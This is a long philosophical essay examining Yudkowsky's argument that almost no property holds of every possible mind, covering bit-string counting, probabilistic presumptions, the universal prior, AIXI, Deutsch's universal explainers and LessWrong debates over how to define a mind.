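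People who make claims about all minds usually have a reason for picking the property they name, but it may be a bad one. Someone who tries to unlock a stranger's phone with their own birthday also has a reason for choosing those digits, but will do no better than chance. According to Yudkowsky, people imagine themselves in the other mind's place. This method has the same flaw, because it leads them to properties that humans share, and would lead them to the same ones whether or not other minds had them.

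### Properties that depend on a single bit

A few months after *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* appeared in 2008, a commenter raised this kind of objection. The commenter accepted the sentences about two to the trillionth power chances if X corresponds to one particular bit in the mind's specification, but wrote that for higher-level properties "this probabilistic argument is not convincing".

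If X is "bit 17 is 1", exactly half of all strings have it. Anyone can produce an exception by taking a string with X and changing bit 17 to 0. As long as the changed string still specifies a mind, "every mind has X" is certainly false. (A later reader of the argument thought that X had to mean something like this, and asked whether philosophers of AI normally used such a notation.)

A higher-level property depends on many bits at once, and often on what happens when the program runs. No single bit stands for curiosity, so we can't remove curiosity from a design by changing a bit chosen in advance. Some properties can't be removed by any change. For example, "at least two of the bits match" involves all three bits of a three-bit design, and it remains true whichever bits we change.

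The commenter gave the halting problem as an example. No mind specified in a trillion bits can predict whether a given Turing machine halts, the commenter argued, and although this claim has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, "we know it never will be". The wording is a little loose, since many minds can tell that some particular program halts. Turing's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program. With that correction the example works, provided that minds are computer programs, as the argument assumes when it represents them as strings of bits.

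Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had qualified his statements by writing that some mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property", and a program that solved the halting problem would lead to a contradiction. So the example doesn't refute the post. But the qualification doesn't settle which properties a mind could consistently lack, and people disagree about whether a property like curiosity is one of them.

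The objector also noted that the halting example holds of everything, not only minds, so we learn nothing about minds from it. The objector suggested instead that every mind's state changes when it receives an input, while a rock's need not. This is less convincing, because a mind could have a filter that discards some signals before they affect anything else. If we then say that a discarded signal was never an "input", the claim is true only by definition.

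The objection shows that the count alone can't refute a claim about a higher-level property, but it gives no reason to think that such claims are usually true. Speaking French, for example, is a higher-level property that depends on many bits, and most humans lack it.

### The discussion of May 2013

The LessWrong discussion in which DaFranker multiplied his probabilities was mainly about whether this kind of argument is valid. The critic who started it summarised Yudkowsky's reasoning in three steps. First, any universal generalisation over minds is very unlikely to be true. Second, the claim that a certain moral argument compels every mind is such a generalisation. Therefore, that claim is very unlikely to be true.

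This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he repeated the count and said that it "would seem to argue" that, for every argument, at least one possible mind doesn't accept it. He gave no probability, and then argued from how physical systems work.

The critic first objected that the opening premise refutes itself. It seems to be a universal generalisation over minds, so if all such generalisations are very unlikely to be true, the premise is too. Its defenders could narrow it to exclude itself, but they would then have to show that it still covers moral arguments, and the critic found no attempt to do this in Yudkowsky's post.

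Several people replied that the premise is about generalisations, not about minds. One of them wrote it as "for most predicates X, it is not the case that every mind has X". A predicate is an expression, such as "is curious", that is true of some things and false of others. In the three-bit example, this means that 255 of the 256 properties don't hold of all eight designs. That is a fact about the list of properties, and choosing a different design doesn't change it.

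The critic was right to accept the reply. Even if the premise is reworded to be formally about minds, as in "every mind is such that most predicates aren't universal", it doesn't refute itself, because "most" allows exceptions and the reworded premise can be one of them. The complaint works only against the original summary, which said "any".

The critic then pointed out that replacing "any" with "most" creates a different problem. Most prime numbers are odd, and 2 is prime, but it doesn't follow that 2 is odd, or even that it is *likely* to be odd.

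The number 2 is the only even prime among the 78,498 primes below a million, just as only one of the 2^N properties is universal. If we know only that somebody picked one of these primes at random, we should be almost certain that it is odd. Once we learn that the number is 2, the share of odd primes no longer matters. The critic argued that people who believe in a universally compelling argument are in the same position, because they have a particular argument in mind, not one picked at random.

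The comparison favours the critic too much in one respect, because it is obvious that 2 is even but not whether every possible mind is curious. A fairer comparison would be with someone who is told that a prime is "the smallest one" and can't work out which number that is. This person can't rule out that the number is odd, but the description is a reason to think it might be unusual, so it would be a mistake to reason as if it had been drawn at random.

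The commenter who had written out the premise agreed with most of this. The premise implies that a randomly selected predicate probably doesn't hold of every mind, but we should also take into account any other reasons to think that a particular one does. Someone who is sure that 2 is even shouldn't become much less sure on learning that the number was drawn at random from the primes. On this view, Yudkowsky's count means only that you shouldn't believe you have a universally compelling argument "unless you have a good ...", not that no such argument exists. The critic agreed, but noted that this doesn't make such arguments likely to be false.

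### How strong is the presumption?

On this view, the count sets a starting presumption, and whether a specific reason can overturn it depends on how strong the presumption is. With eight designs and a starting probability of 1/256, the odds are 255 to 1 against a universal claim. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would change the odds to 1,000 to 255 in favour and raise the probability to about 80 per cent.

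With larger spaces the presumption soon becomes impossible to overturn. At least two bits match in every ten-bit design, and the proof takes one line. Suppose a careful reader accepts a faulty proof one time in a million, so that reading and accepting a proof multiplies the odds by about a million. If this reader starts from the literal count for ten-bit designs, which is about one in 10^308, then after accepting the proof they should still give the claim a probability of only about one in 10^302. (Standard probability theory gives every provable claim a probability of 1 from the start. The calculation is for a person who isn't yet sure that the proof is right.)

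With a trillion bits, no proof that a human has ever checked would noticeably change the probability. A reader who started from the count would have to reject Turing's theorem along with every other universal claim. Nobody reasons this way, so nobody uses the count as a starting probability for claims that people have reasons to make.

The commenter's advice not to believe such a claim without a good reason still makes sense if the presumption is much weaker. But the presumption must then rest on something other than the number of designs, such as how often people have been wrong when they generalised from the few minds they knew, or whether the property seems related to being a mind. One commenter under the 2008 post called universal truths about minds "extremely rare" and in the same sentence offered one, that no intelligent being can predict its own actions. This is consistent, because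 if true universals are rare, a person who proposes one needs an argument for it, and the commenter may have had one.

Arbital's comparison is easier to defend. Arbital says only that a claim about all possible AIs is much more dubious than a claim about at least one. If every possible AI has a property, and at least one AI is possible, then at least one has the property. The claim about all of them can therefore never be more probable than the claim about one, whatever the property and however large the space. This doesn't show that the claim about all of them is always much more dubious. If a property is necessary, both claims are true, and someone with a proof of this should be almost equally confident in each.

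### Who has to give a reason?

By the end of the discussion, both sides accepted that the burden of proof falls on the person who makes the universal claim. According to DaFranker, somebody who believes in a universally compelling argument must show that the structure of minds forces every mind to be able to receive and understand arguments, and that one particular argument convinces them all of the same thing.

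This is a fair demand, and the proof about the halting problem meets it. The proof starts with an arbitrary program that supposedly solves the problem, and uses it to build a second program for which the first gives the wrong answer. It assumes nothing else about how the first program works, so it covers even programs no one has imagined. To defend "every mind is curious" in a similar way, someone would need a definition of a mind that doesn't already include curiosity, and an argument from that definition that applies equally to strange and familiar minds. "I can't imagine an incurious mind" doesn't meet the demand, because it is a claim about one person's imagination.

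DaFranker also argued that defenders would rarely succeed. A mind that understands arguments needs a great deal of machinery, including some way to represent beliefs, weigh new information against them and revise them. He thought it unlikely that minds must have all this, because "A" is always more likely than "A and B". The correct rule is that "A" is at least as likely as "A and B", and the two can be equally likely. For example, a number is exactly as likely to be a multiple of 6 as to be an even multiple of 6, because every multiple of 6 is even. In the same way, "this is a mind and it can weigh evidence" is less likely than "this is a mind" only if some minds can't weigh evidence. A defender of the universal claim denies that any such minds exist, and the rule about A and B doesn't settle whether the defender is right.

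The critic's main objection was that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Giving each mind a chance above zero of lacking X, whether 50 per cent or one in a billion, assumes that a mind could lack X, which anyone who thinks every mind must have X already denies.

A sceptic can answer that the 50 per cent only expresses ignorance, but it is a rather odd kind of ignorance. Suppose someone has never thought about whether at least two bits match in every three-bit design. If they give each of the eight designs an independent 50 per cent chance of having a match, they are committed to odds of 255 to 1 against the claim before considering any reason for or against it.

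The charge doesn't help the defender much, though. Someone who simply asserts that X is necessary has also assumed what they need to prove, and the critic agreed that believers in universally compelling arguments had not met their burden of proof in that discussion, or perhaps anywhere.

When someone offers a reason to think that all possible minds have some property X, a sceptic has to address that reason. They can find a faulty step in it, or describe a mind that lacks X and show that such a mind is possible. Repeating that almost no properties are universal doesn't address the reason, because the defender can accept the theorem and still maintain that X is an exception.

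## How many different minds fit in a trillion bits?

Yudkowsky's two to the trillionth power is a number of strings. The number of minds is smaller, because many strings do nothing when a computer runs them and many others do the same thing as one another. How much smaller depends on what makes two minds different, which Yudkowsky did not specify.

### Strings and the machines that read them

There are 15 strings of up to three bits: the empty string, two of one bit, four of two bits and eight of three. If we put a 1 in front of each and read the result as a binary number, we get the whole numbers from 1 to 15. The empty string becomes 1, 01 becomes 101, which is 5, and 111 becomes 1111, which is 15. In the same way, the strings of up to n bits match the whole numbers from 1 to 2^(n+1) − 1.

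Yampolskiy uses this link between strings and whole numbers to count minds. He treats a mind as a program that shows intelligence when run, so every mind has a number, although not every number encodes a mind. He adds that a string needs an embodiment to be a mind, and he assumes that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is available to provide one.

A string's meaning depends on the machine that reads it. A computer treats 01000001 as the letter A in a text file and as the number 65 in a calculation, and a file that plays chess on one computer may crash another. The choice of machine therefore affects which minds fit in a trillion bits. In principle, an engineer could build a machine that runs a complete human mind whenever it receives the single bit 1.

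The effect has a limit, which Jürgen Schmidhuber describes in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), an essay about programs that generate universes. For any two universal machines, adding a fixed prefix to the first machine's programs lets the second machine run them. If this prefix is 100 million bits long, a mind that takes n bits on the first machine takes at most n plus 100 million on the second. The extra bits are only a ten-thousandth of a trillion, so switching machines would matter only for designs close to the bound. But an ordinary computer would need a prefix containing the human mind to imitate the machine that has that mind built in.

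### What a specification includes

Yudkowsky limited the space to minds whose makeup someone can specify in a trillion bits, and a specification can be far smaller than the thing it specifies, as he discusses in another post, *Complexity and Intelligence*. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a pattern is the length of the shortest program that produces it, given unlimited working memory. Yudkowsky suggests that our universe might have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 500 bits, because a program that contained only the laws of physics could generate all of it. The Earth alone would take far more, since the program would also need to pick out one planet. Similarly, 400 bits might be enough to generate a civilisation that spans galaxies, but singling out one brain takes many more.

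If a specification can be a recipe of this kind, the bound includes some minds that are much larger than a trillion bits. The number of designs doesn't increase, as long as each recipe describes one mind.

It is unclear whether a description of an adult human fits in a trillion bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters worth two bits each, so a trillion bits can hold more than 150 genomes. But a genome produces a human only in a living cell, which acts as the machine that reads it, and it contains nothing the person later learns. By common estimates, an adult brain has 100 trillion or more synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A file with one bit per synapse would be at least 100 times too long. A shorter description may exist, but nobody knows how short it could be.

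### Strings that encode no mind

Yampolskiy proposes listing every mind by taking the whole numbers in order, testing whether each one encodes a mind, and keeping those that do. He points out that the test is the hard part. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He suggests getting round this by putting a time limit on the test.

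A fixed time limit would exclude any mind too slow to show intelligence before the test ended. This conflicts with one of his own proofs that there are infinitely many minds. He takes a program and makes versions with a delay of one nanosecond after every step, two nanoseconds, and so on, and he counts each version as a new mind. A fixed limit would reject all but a finite number of them.

Nobody knows what share of strings encode minds, but the number that do could be enormous even if the share is tiny. Suppose a billion of the trillion bits must have exact values for a mind to run. The other 999 billion bits could vary, which would leave 2^(999 billion) strings.

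### Different programs with the same behaviour

Two different programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One starts at zero and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The other multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. For n = 100, both print 5,050. They are different strings that compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input. We can also make endless duplicates of either program by adding instructions that it never reaches.

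Programs can greatly outnumber the behaviours they produce. Only 16 functions take two bits as input and return one bit, because there are four possible inputs and each can lead to a 0 or a 1. There are 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 bits. If each string were a program that computed one of the 16 functions, at least 131,072 programs would compute the same one.

Minds have far more possible behaviours than these small functions. In another proof that there are infinitely many minds, Yampolskiy takes a mind M whose favourite number is N, copies it, changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeats. The trillion-bit bound eventually stops this process, but if M takes up a billion bits, 999 billion remain for the number, which gives 2^(999 billion) minds. Each gives a different answer when asked for its favourite number, so none are duplicates. Written out, the number of these minds has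 about 300.7 billion digits, while the number of strings has about 301 billion.

A vast number of minds therefore remain after correcting for duplicates, but this example doesn't show much diversity among them. If M is curious and its favourite number has no effect on its curiosity, then all the versions of M are curious, so they count as only one case when testing a claim about curiosity.

### One person on two days

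Yampolskiy holds that two minds are different if one knows a single fact the other doesn't. By this standard, identical twins have different minds, and a perfect copy of a mind becomes a different mind as soon as it has experiences of its own. He adds that someone who is drunk, in pain or short of sleep effectively has a different mind temporarily. He also notes that the idea, taken to the extreme, implies that learning anything turns you into a different mind.

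Whether one person on Monday and Tuesday counts as one design or two depends on what "design" means. If the design is her genome, she is the same design on both days. If it includes what she has learned, she is two, because on Tuesday she remembers what she ate on Monday evening. If it is the exact state of her brain, she becomes a new design many times a second. If it is her behaviour, she is one design if behaviour means how she would respond to every possible life from birth, and two if it means how she would respond from that day on.

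Yudkowsky's post uses more than one of these standards for telling minds apart. He puts all humans in a tiny dot because they share one brain architecture, which ignores differences in their memories. But when he counts strings, he treats any two that differ by a single bit as different minds.

The standard for what counts as one mind can affect whether a universal claim is true, as well as how many minds it covers. If a mind is a brain state at one moment, a curious person in a dreamless sleep might refute "every mind is curious". Anyone who makes that claim seriously will reply that they meant minds over a whole life. The standard also has to be fine enough to separate minds that differ in the property under discussion. If the two adding programs count as one because they behave alike, we can't ask whether the combined program works by repeated addition, since one version does and the other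 doesn't.

Exact copies also make minds hard to count. Functionalism is the view that a mind is a particular kind of functional system, defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) argues that the standard version gives absurd results when someone makes a molecule-by-molecule copy of a person. There should then be two persons, but he argues that functionalism implies three, or perhaps only one. Pruss is counting persons, whereas Yudkowsky counts designs, so a thousand exact copies count as one design. Yampolskiy calls minds theoretically immortal because a mind's number stays on the list whether or not anything is running that mind.

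### Culture and hardware

A commenter under *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* argued that minds are less diverse than the post suggests. The commenter wrote that a good enough simulation of a scanned human brain's key circuits would be equivalent to the original mind, whatever it was made of. The exact algorithms wouldn't matter either, since any algorithm with the same inputs and outputs could replace a circuit. The commenter also called minds "memetic", meaning that they come from culture more than from DNA, so a clone of Einstein raised by wolves would have "a sort of smart wolf mind" in a human body. The commenter concluded that the first human-level AIs would probably have minds close to ours.

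Another commenter argued that a cloned wolf raised by Einsteins would not become another Einstein, because a wolf's brain can't support such a mind. Learning a human language takes specialised machinery that evolved for that purpose. The commenter also pointed out that equivalent programs can differ greatly in practice. For example, an ordinary computer can emulate a quantum computer, but only with an exponential slowdown.

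Functional equivalence is a valid correction to the count, because equivalent programs should count once if we are counting behaviours. But merging duplicates doesn't make the remaining behaviours any more alike. Nor does it support the claim about culture, as the first commenter thought, since an equivalent copy of a brain would also reproduce its inborn abilities. The example of Einstein and the wolves even suggests that minds can differ more, because one genome produces two very different minds. Minds that all grew up in the same culture could be alike, but the similarity would come from their upbringing. According to the reply about the wolf, a mind's starting design also limits what any culture can teach it.

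### Are all general minds alike in kind?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that everything that can think creates knowledge in fundamentally the same way. The method, which he takes from Popper, is to guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create understanding, so the claim doesn't cover a chess program.

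Deutsch also relies on the theory of computation. He argues that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.

Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted at length in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, takes the same position. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers or pencil and paper can make up for it. If Rees means that we lack something else, Deutsch takes him to be claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch compares to an appeal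 to the supernatural. He tentatively assumes that every AI would be a "general-purpose explainer", and therefore a person.

If Deutsch is right, minds that can create explanations differ in their knowledge, speed and memory but not in what they could come to understand. His view wouldn't reduce the number of strings, because minds with different knowledge still need different specifications. But it would support the conditional universal claim that every mind that can create explanations can understand whatever any other such mind can.

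Several readers in the LessWrong discussion disagreed. One argued that a truly universal machine must have infinite memory and be infinitely programmable, and that humans meet neither requirement. We can't wipe and reload our brains, which may have fixed structures built in, such as the innate grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed. On this view, limits on memory also limit which theories a person can entertain. Another reader answered that people can create extra memory whenever they need it.

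A different critic objected that computing a result is not the same as understanding it. With endless time and an infinite notebook, the critic could probably work out A(5,5), a value of the fast-growing Ackermann function, but this would have little to do with understanding the answer. alanf, a commenter defending Deutsch, replied that the extracts are not about the ability to run any program, since Deutsch allows for several levels of universality. The critic accepted this but said it removes the strong reason for believing in universal explainers. No human could give an example of an idea that no human could think of, even if such an idea existed.

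The critic's last point seems right. Turing proved in 1936 that one machine can carry out any other machine's computations, given enough time and memory. But someone could follow every instruction in an AGI's program by hand and still not know what the AGI was thinking about. The proof doesn't rule out thoughts that this person would never understand, so Deutsch needs a separate argument about explanation.

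He also has to account for differences among humans. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in a national survey scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't total a bank deposit slip. This raises the question of whether they could explain quantum computing. If every healthy brain is a universal explainer, the difference has to lie in what people know and want to learn, and a survey of what they can do today doesn't settle whether it does.

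Yampolskiy reaches the opposite conclusion from Deutsch by counting states. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have many more, so he infers that humans could never fully understand those minds. This follows if fully understanding another mind requires a separate human mental state for each of its states. But people understand how addition works without having a separate brain state for every possible sum, and they can store intermediate results on paper.

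Neither side can settle the matter by citing the number of designs. To refute Deutsch, someone would need to describe a mind that creates explanations but could never grasp some particular one. Deutsch might then deny that it was a general intelligence, because he requires an AGI to be open to the whole space of ideas. The more he relied on that requirement, the closer his claim would come to being true by definition. He is at least as cautious as Yudkowsky about predicting what such minds will think, writing that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think without running it.

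### Why counting strings favours short programs

If every string has equal weight, some programs get far more weight than others. Suppose a machine reads bits from left to right until it has a complete program, then runs the program and ignores the remaining bits. It has only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of them is the beginning of another, so it is always clear where a program ends.

Of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, 512 start with the program 0, 256 start with 10, and 128 start with each of the other two programs. In general, a program of k bits leaves n − k bits free in a string of n bits, so 2^(n−k) of the 2^n strings start with it, a share of 2^-k.

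A program's share of the strings does not depend on their length n, so raising the bound from a trillion bits to a quadrillion would not change the share of any program that already fits. A program's own length matters a great deal, since one that is 100 bits shorter than another gets 2^100, or about 10^30, times as many strings.

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff used this idea in the 1960s to define what is now called the *universal prior*. The prior gives each output a weight equal to the sum of 2^-k over all the programs that produce it, where k is the program's length. This weight is the probability that the machine would produce the output if we chose its input bits by tossing a coin. It depends mostly on whether the output has a short program, though having many programs also increases it.

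The universal prior doesn't provide a neutral way to weight minds. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever finish. It also depends on the choice of machine. Even if a 100-bit prefix is enough to translate programs from one machine to another, the weights on the two machines can differ by a factor of about 10^30.

Whether the bits after a program M are only filler depends on M. If M doesn't use the 999 billion bits that follow it, all 2^(999 billion) strings encode the same mind, but if M contains an instruction to read those bits as its favourite number, each string encodes a different mind.

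### What changes in a recount

Suppose that on the four-program machine, programs 0 and 111 both produce behaviour A, program 10 produces B and program 110 produces C. The share of each behaviour depends on what we count.

| What gets equal weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ten-bit string | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Each program | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Each behaviour | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

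"Most minds do A" is true if we count strings and false if we count programs or behaviours. "Every mind does A" is false whichever we count, because program 10 does B and one exception refutes a universal claim. The existence reading also holds if we change the weighting, since giving a mind less weight doesn't remove it from the space. The cautionary reading doesn't require an exact count.

Claims about most minds are harder to defend. *Artificial Fun* (2016), which builds on Yampolskiy's count, argues that most possible minds are more intelligent than human minds because humans can perform only a limited number of cognitive algorithms. But a mind outside the human range could also be less intelligent. Yampolskiy's delays alone would provide infinitely many minds slower than any human. In an infinite list of slow and brilliant minds, either kind could make up nine-tenths of the list, depending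 on the order in which we put them.

The probability reading also depends on what we count. Under DaFranker's coin-toss model, a universal claim has practically no chance of being true if we count the 1,024 strings, but a 1/16 chance if we count the four programs and a 1/8 chance if we count the three behaviours. With a trillion bits, all three counts could still be enormous, but under the model, every version of M with a new favourite number would count as another chance to find an incurious mind.

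## Which systems count as minds?

Only a string that encodes a mind can be an exception to a universal claim about minds, so the truth of the claim depends on which strings count as minds. In the three-bit example, only one of the 256 properties belonged to all eight designs. Suppose instead that only the four strings with at least two 1s (011, 101, 110 and 111) are minds. A property holds of every mind if its set contains these four strings. The set may include or exclude each of the other four, so 2^4, or 16, of the 256 properties now hold of every mind.

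One of the 16 properties that every mind shares is "the first or the second bit is 1". A mind has at least two 1s, so it has at most one 0, and its first two bits can't both be 0. The property fails only for 000 and 001, which aren't minds. If we decide to count 001 as a mind, the claim that every mind has this property becomes false, and the number of shared properties drops from 16 to 8. This number halves with each string we admit and doubles with each one we exclude. Narrowing the definition can therefore make a false universal claim true, and any claim that was already true stays true.

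A narrower definition of "mind" makes more universal claims true because it leaves fewer strings that could refute them. The remaining minds don't become more alike when we exclude other strings. All 16 properties contain the same four minds and differ only in which non-minds they also contain.

### A missing definition

Readers noticed in 2008 that *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* doesn't define "mind". One commenter listed the available clues: a mind is an optimisation process, human brains produce minds, evolution isn't a mind, and the theoretical agent AIXI may or may not be one. The commenter asked whether readers had to rely on Yudkowsky's hunches, and suggested dropping the word.

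The next day's post drew the same complaint. Phil Goetz, who had earlier objected to the comparison with a petunia, wrote that Yudkowsky was using "mind" for something like any computable function. Goetz wanted the word to mean a control program that lets an agent achieve goals in the real world. He pointed out that the real world restricts such programs a great deal, more so if no other mind is looking after them, and still more if they live in a society or compete for resources. He suggested that sufficiently intelligent AIs might then vary less than human minds do. That is a guess, since he had no way to measure the variation in either group, but he was right that each condition removes possible exceptions to a universal claim.

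Yampolskiy equates minds with software, which makes the category very broad. He traces the subject back to "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", a 1984 paper by the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. Sloman thought that the space of possible systems has many divisions, each marking a difference in what systems can do, rather than one major boundary between things with minds and things without. He thought it would be better to ask which systems can learn, make plans, or form beliefs about other minds, and to make a separate claim about each group.

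Whether a system counts as a mind may sometimes have no right answer. One thought experiment describes a *tredecim*, a creature made up of thirteen animals that live as a single cluster. When the cluster breaks up, it sobs and weeps as if in pain, but none of the thirteen animals feels any pain. The cluster contains at least thirteen minds, and there may be no fact about whether the cluster itself is a fourteenth. If the cluster lacked a property that every undisputed mind has, the claim that every mind has this property would be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

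It can also be unclear where a mind ends. A commenter under the second post imagined a computer copy of his own brain, attached to a small speech recogniser. Whenever the recogniser detects "Is the sky blue?", it resets the copy to the state it was once in after hearing "Is the sky green?", so the copy presumably answers no. The commenter would call the copy a mind and the recogniser something external to it, so in his view no mind has denied that the sky is blue. This is plausible when the recogniser is a separate box, but it would be harder to maintain if a programmer had written the same reset into the copy's own code, because brains also contain parts that interrupt or override other parts.

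### Natural selection and AIXI

Natural selection is one of two doubtful cases Yudkowsky discusses. It designs complex organisms and selects among complex strategies, but he places it outside his sphere of minds. Natural selection can't look ahead, because a mutation spreads because of its present effects, regardless of what it might make possible later. If natural selection were a mind, it would refute the claim that every mind can consider an outcome before it happens.

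Few people would call natural selection a mind, and Yudkowsky is entitled to leave it out, despite his own warning about calling things "by definition" not minds. The warning is fair when someone changes the definition to save a claim. If a person says that every mind is curious, meets an incurious one, and then denies that it is a mind, they are now saying only that every curious mind is curious. The warning doesn't apply to someone who fixes a definition first and then works out what follows from it, as mathematicians do. In the three-bit example, the definition is only about the number of 1s, and it takes a short argument to show that the first two bits can't both be 0.

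The other doubtful case is AIXI, which the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI is an idealised agent that, at each step, chooses an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far. It gives each remaining program of k bits a weight of 2^-k, as in Solomonoff's universal prior. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining steps.

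Suppose two programs remain, one of three bits and one of five, and AIXI has one step left. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives the first program a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The left lever gives a reward of 1 if the first program is correct and nothing otherwise. The right lever gives a reward of 3 if the second program is correct and nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left one.

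Hutter's definition fits on one line, but no computer can carry it out exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly. Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time.

Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI is "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power, because it can't even recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who had worked with Hutter and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked in the comments for a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky referred him to an old mailing-list argument about the computable version of AIXI. Legg guessed that the computable version could be broken, but said he would treat the claim about AIXI itself as an opinion until he saw a proof.

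Another commenter proposed giving AIXI a webcam and a mirror, and rewarding it only when it printed "I recognize myself". It would eventually learn to print this every time. Someone asked what would happen if AIXI accidentally destroyed its own brain first. The design does have a real gap here. Every program that AIXI considers is computable and AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. AIXI could learn which words earn a reward but have no way to represent the fact that it is the machine in the mirror.

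Even if Yudkowsky is right about the mirror, it isn't clear why that would disqualify AIXI as a mind. Human babies usually can't recognise themselves in a mirror until about eighteen months. If minds must be able to recognise themselves, then "every mind can recognise itself" is true by definition, which is the kind of move he warns against. He says only that AIXI "arguably" belongs outside the category, and his stated test is whether *we* would recognise it as a mind. But this test makes the boundary depend on human impressions, which he thinks are unreliable about strange minds.

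If AIXI counts as a mind, Turing's theorem doesn't prove that no mind can solve the halting problem, which is one of the better candidates for a true universal claim. The theorem covers every computer program, including AIXItl, but AIXI isn't a program. Anyone who knew AIXI's weights exactly could use them to work out which programs halt.

Calling minds a kind of optimisation process doesn't settle these cases. In a LessWrong discussion in November 2013, Vaniver suggested that optimisation might be necessary but not sufficient for being a mind. Vaniver used "optimisation" to mean taking in information and acting on it in a way that narrows the range of possible futures, making things better by some standard. An opponent replied that this is empty if any standard will do, because whatever a system brings about can then be called its goal. The opponent also doubted that the human mind as a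 whole optimises for anything.

### Minds that function

The 2013 discussion was mainly about universally compelling arguments. The opening post argued that there are none, even in mathematics and science, because some possible minds reject basic rules of logic. Several commenters replied that nobody who talks about universally compelling arguments means to include such minds, but they disagreed about how to exclude them.

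A commenter called dspeyer proposed counting only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment. He defined a functioning mind as one that tends to get what it desires more often than it would if it didn't desire it. As a counterexample, he described a mind that doesn't want to die, believes that a certain poison will kill it, and concludes that it should drink the poison. Once it does, it dies and is no longer a mind. He thought that if we ignore such minds, universally compelling arguments do exist, "at least in math and maybe elsewhere".

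This definition doesn't mention logic, so it doesn't assume the conclusion. Suppose a mind that wants water finds some on 60 days out of 100, and would find it on only 40 if it didn't want any. Then the mind is functioning, at least with respect to water. We can find this out without asking which arguments it accepts, and then investigate whether minds that pass the test share any rules of reasoning.

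Kaj Sotala objected that a mind can do well by refusing to be persuaded. Some people benefit from ignoring scientific arguments in favour of religious ones, or from ignoring true claims that are unpopular. A commenter, Vulture, doubted that this could apply to the basic principles of reasoning, and asked when a mind could ignore them and still work. The answer was that it might ignore them only in some situations. Vulture then gave the example of someone so afraid of death that they can stay sane only by believing they personally are immortal.

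Vulture's example shows that the restriction achieves less than dspeyer hoped. A mind that always broke a rule of logic might be unable to cross a road, but one that breaks it only when thinking about its own death can hold a job and raise children. Functioning minds may all have to follow certain rules most of the time, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular argument will persuade them all.

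The restriction also depends on the environment. The poison drinker survives if a nurse takes away the cup, and Goetz had already noted that minds without a guardian face tighter limits. Some odd minds could even survive on their own. A mind might want to die, believe that the poison would kill it, and conclude that it should *not* drink. Its strange desire and reasoning cancel out, so it lives as long as anyone else. By dspeyer's definition it still isn't functioning, because it never gets what it wants.

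### Minds that are sane

Another commenter said that a "universally compelling argument" could mean one that convinces everything, even a rock, or one that persuades every "sufficiently sane/intelligent" mind. The commenter thought it well established that no argument convinces everything, but expected all sane minds to end up accepting relativity and quantum mechanics, or at least something close to them.

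Said Achmiz called this a dodge. He argued that "sufficiently sane" seems to mean only that a mind follows our rules of logic and learns from experience roughly as we do. In that case, we are calling an argument compelling to all minds after excluding any mind that couldn't find it compelling. We could defend any claim this way. If a mind doesn't agree that ice cream is delicious, we can say that it lacks the property that makes ice cream taste good, and so hardly counts as a mind.

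Tyrrell McAllister replied that sanity can be defined without listing any rules. On his definition, a mind is sufficiently sane if it has a strong enough tendency to draw true conclusions from a wide enough variety of evidence. We believe that our rules of logic lead to true conclusions, so we infer that a sane mind will follow them. He added that if a world could somehow exist where one of these rules failed, a sane mind there wouldn't follow it.

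If we define a good navigator as someone who keeps track of their latitude, then "every good navigator keeps track of their latitude" is true by definition. If we instead define a good navigator as someone who usually reaches the right port, the same statement is a discovery, and it could turn out to be false. McAllister's definition is of the second kind, so the objection that it is circular fails.

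Part of Achmiz's worry remains in practice. To test whether a mind draws true conclusions, we have to use our own rules to decide which conclusions are true. The commenter TheAncientGeek pointed out that if a mind seems to have everything it needs but rejects our arguments, we may be wrong. He suggested that we could inspect its code as well as its behaviour, but Achmiz asked how he could do that with the minds around him.

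McAllister's definition also needs a threshold, which he left open with the word "sufficient". Suppose a sane mind must draw the right conclusion from at least 990 of 1,000 bodies of evidence. It could then be wrong about any ten of them, so for each of the 1,000 arguments, a mind could reject it and still be sane. To guarantee that every sane mind accepts a given argument, we would have to require a perfect score, at least on arguments of that kind. But no human would be sane by that standard, and the universal claim would again follow directly from the definition.

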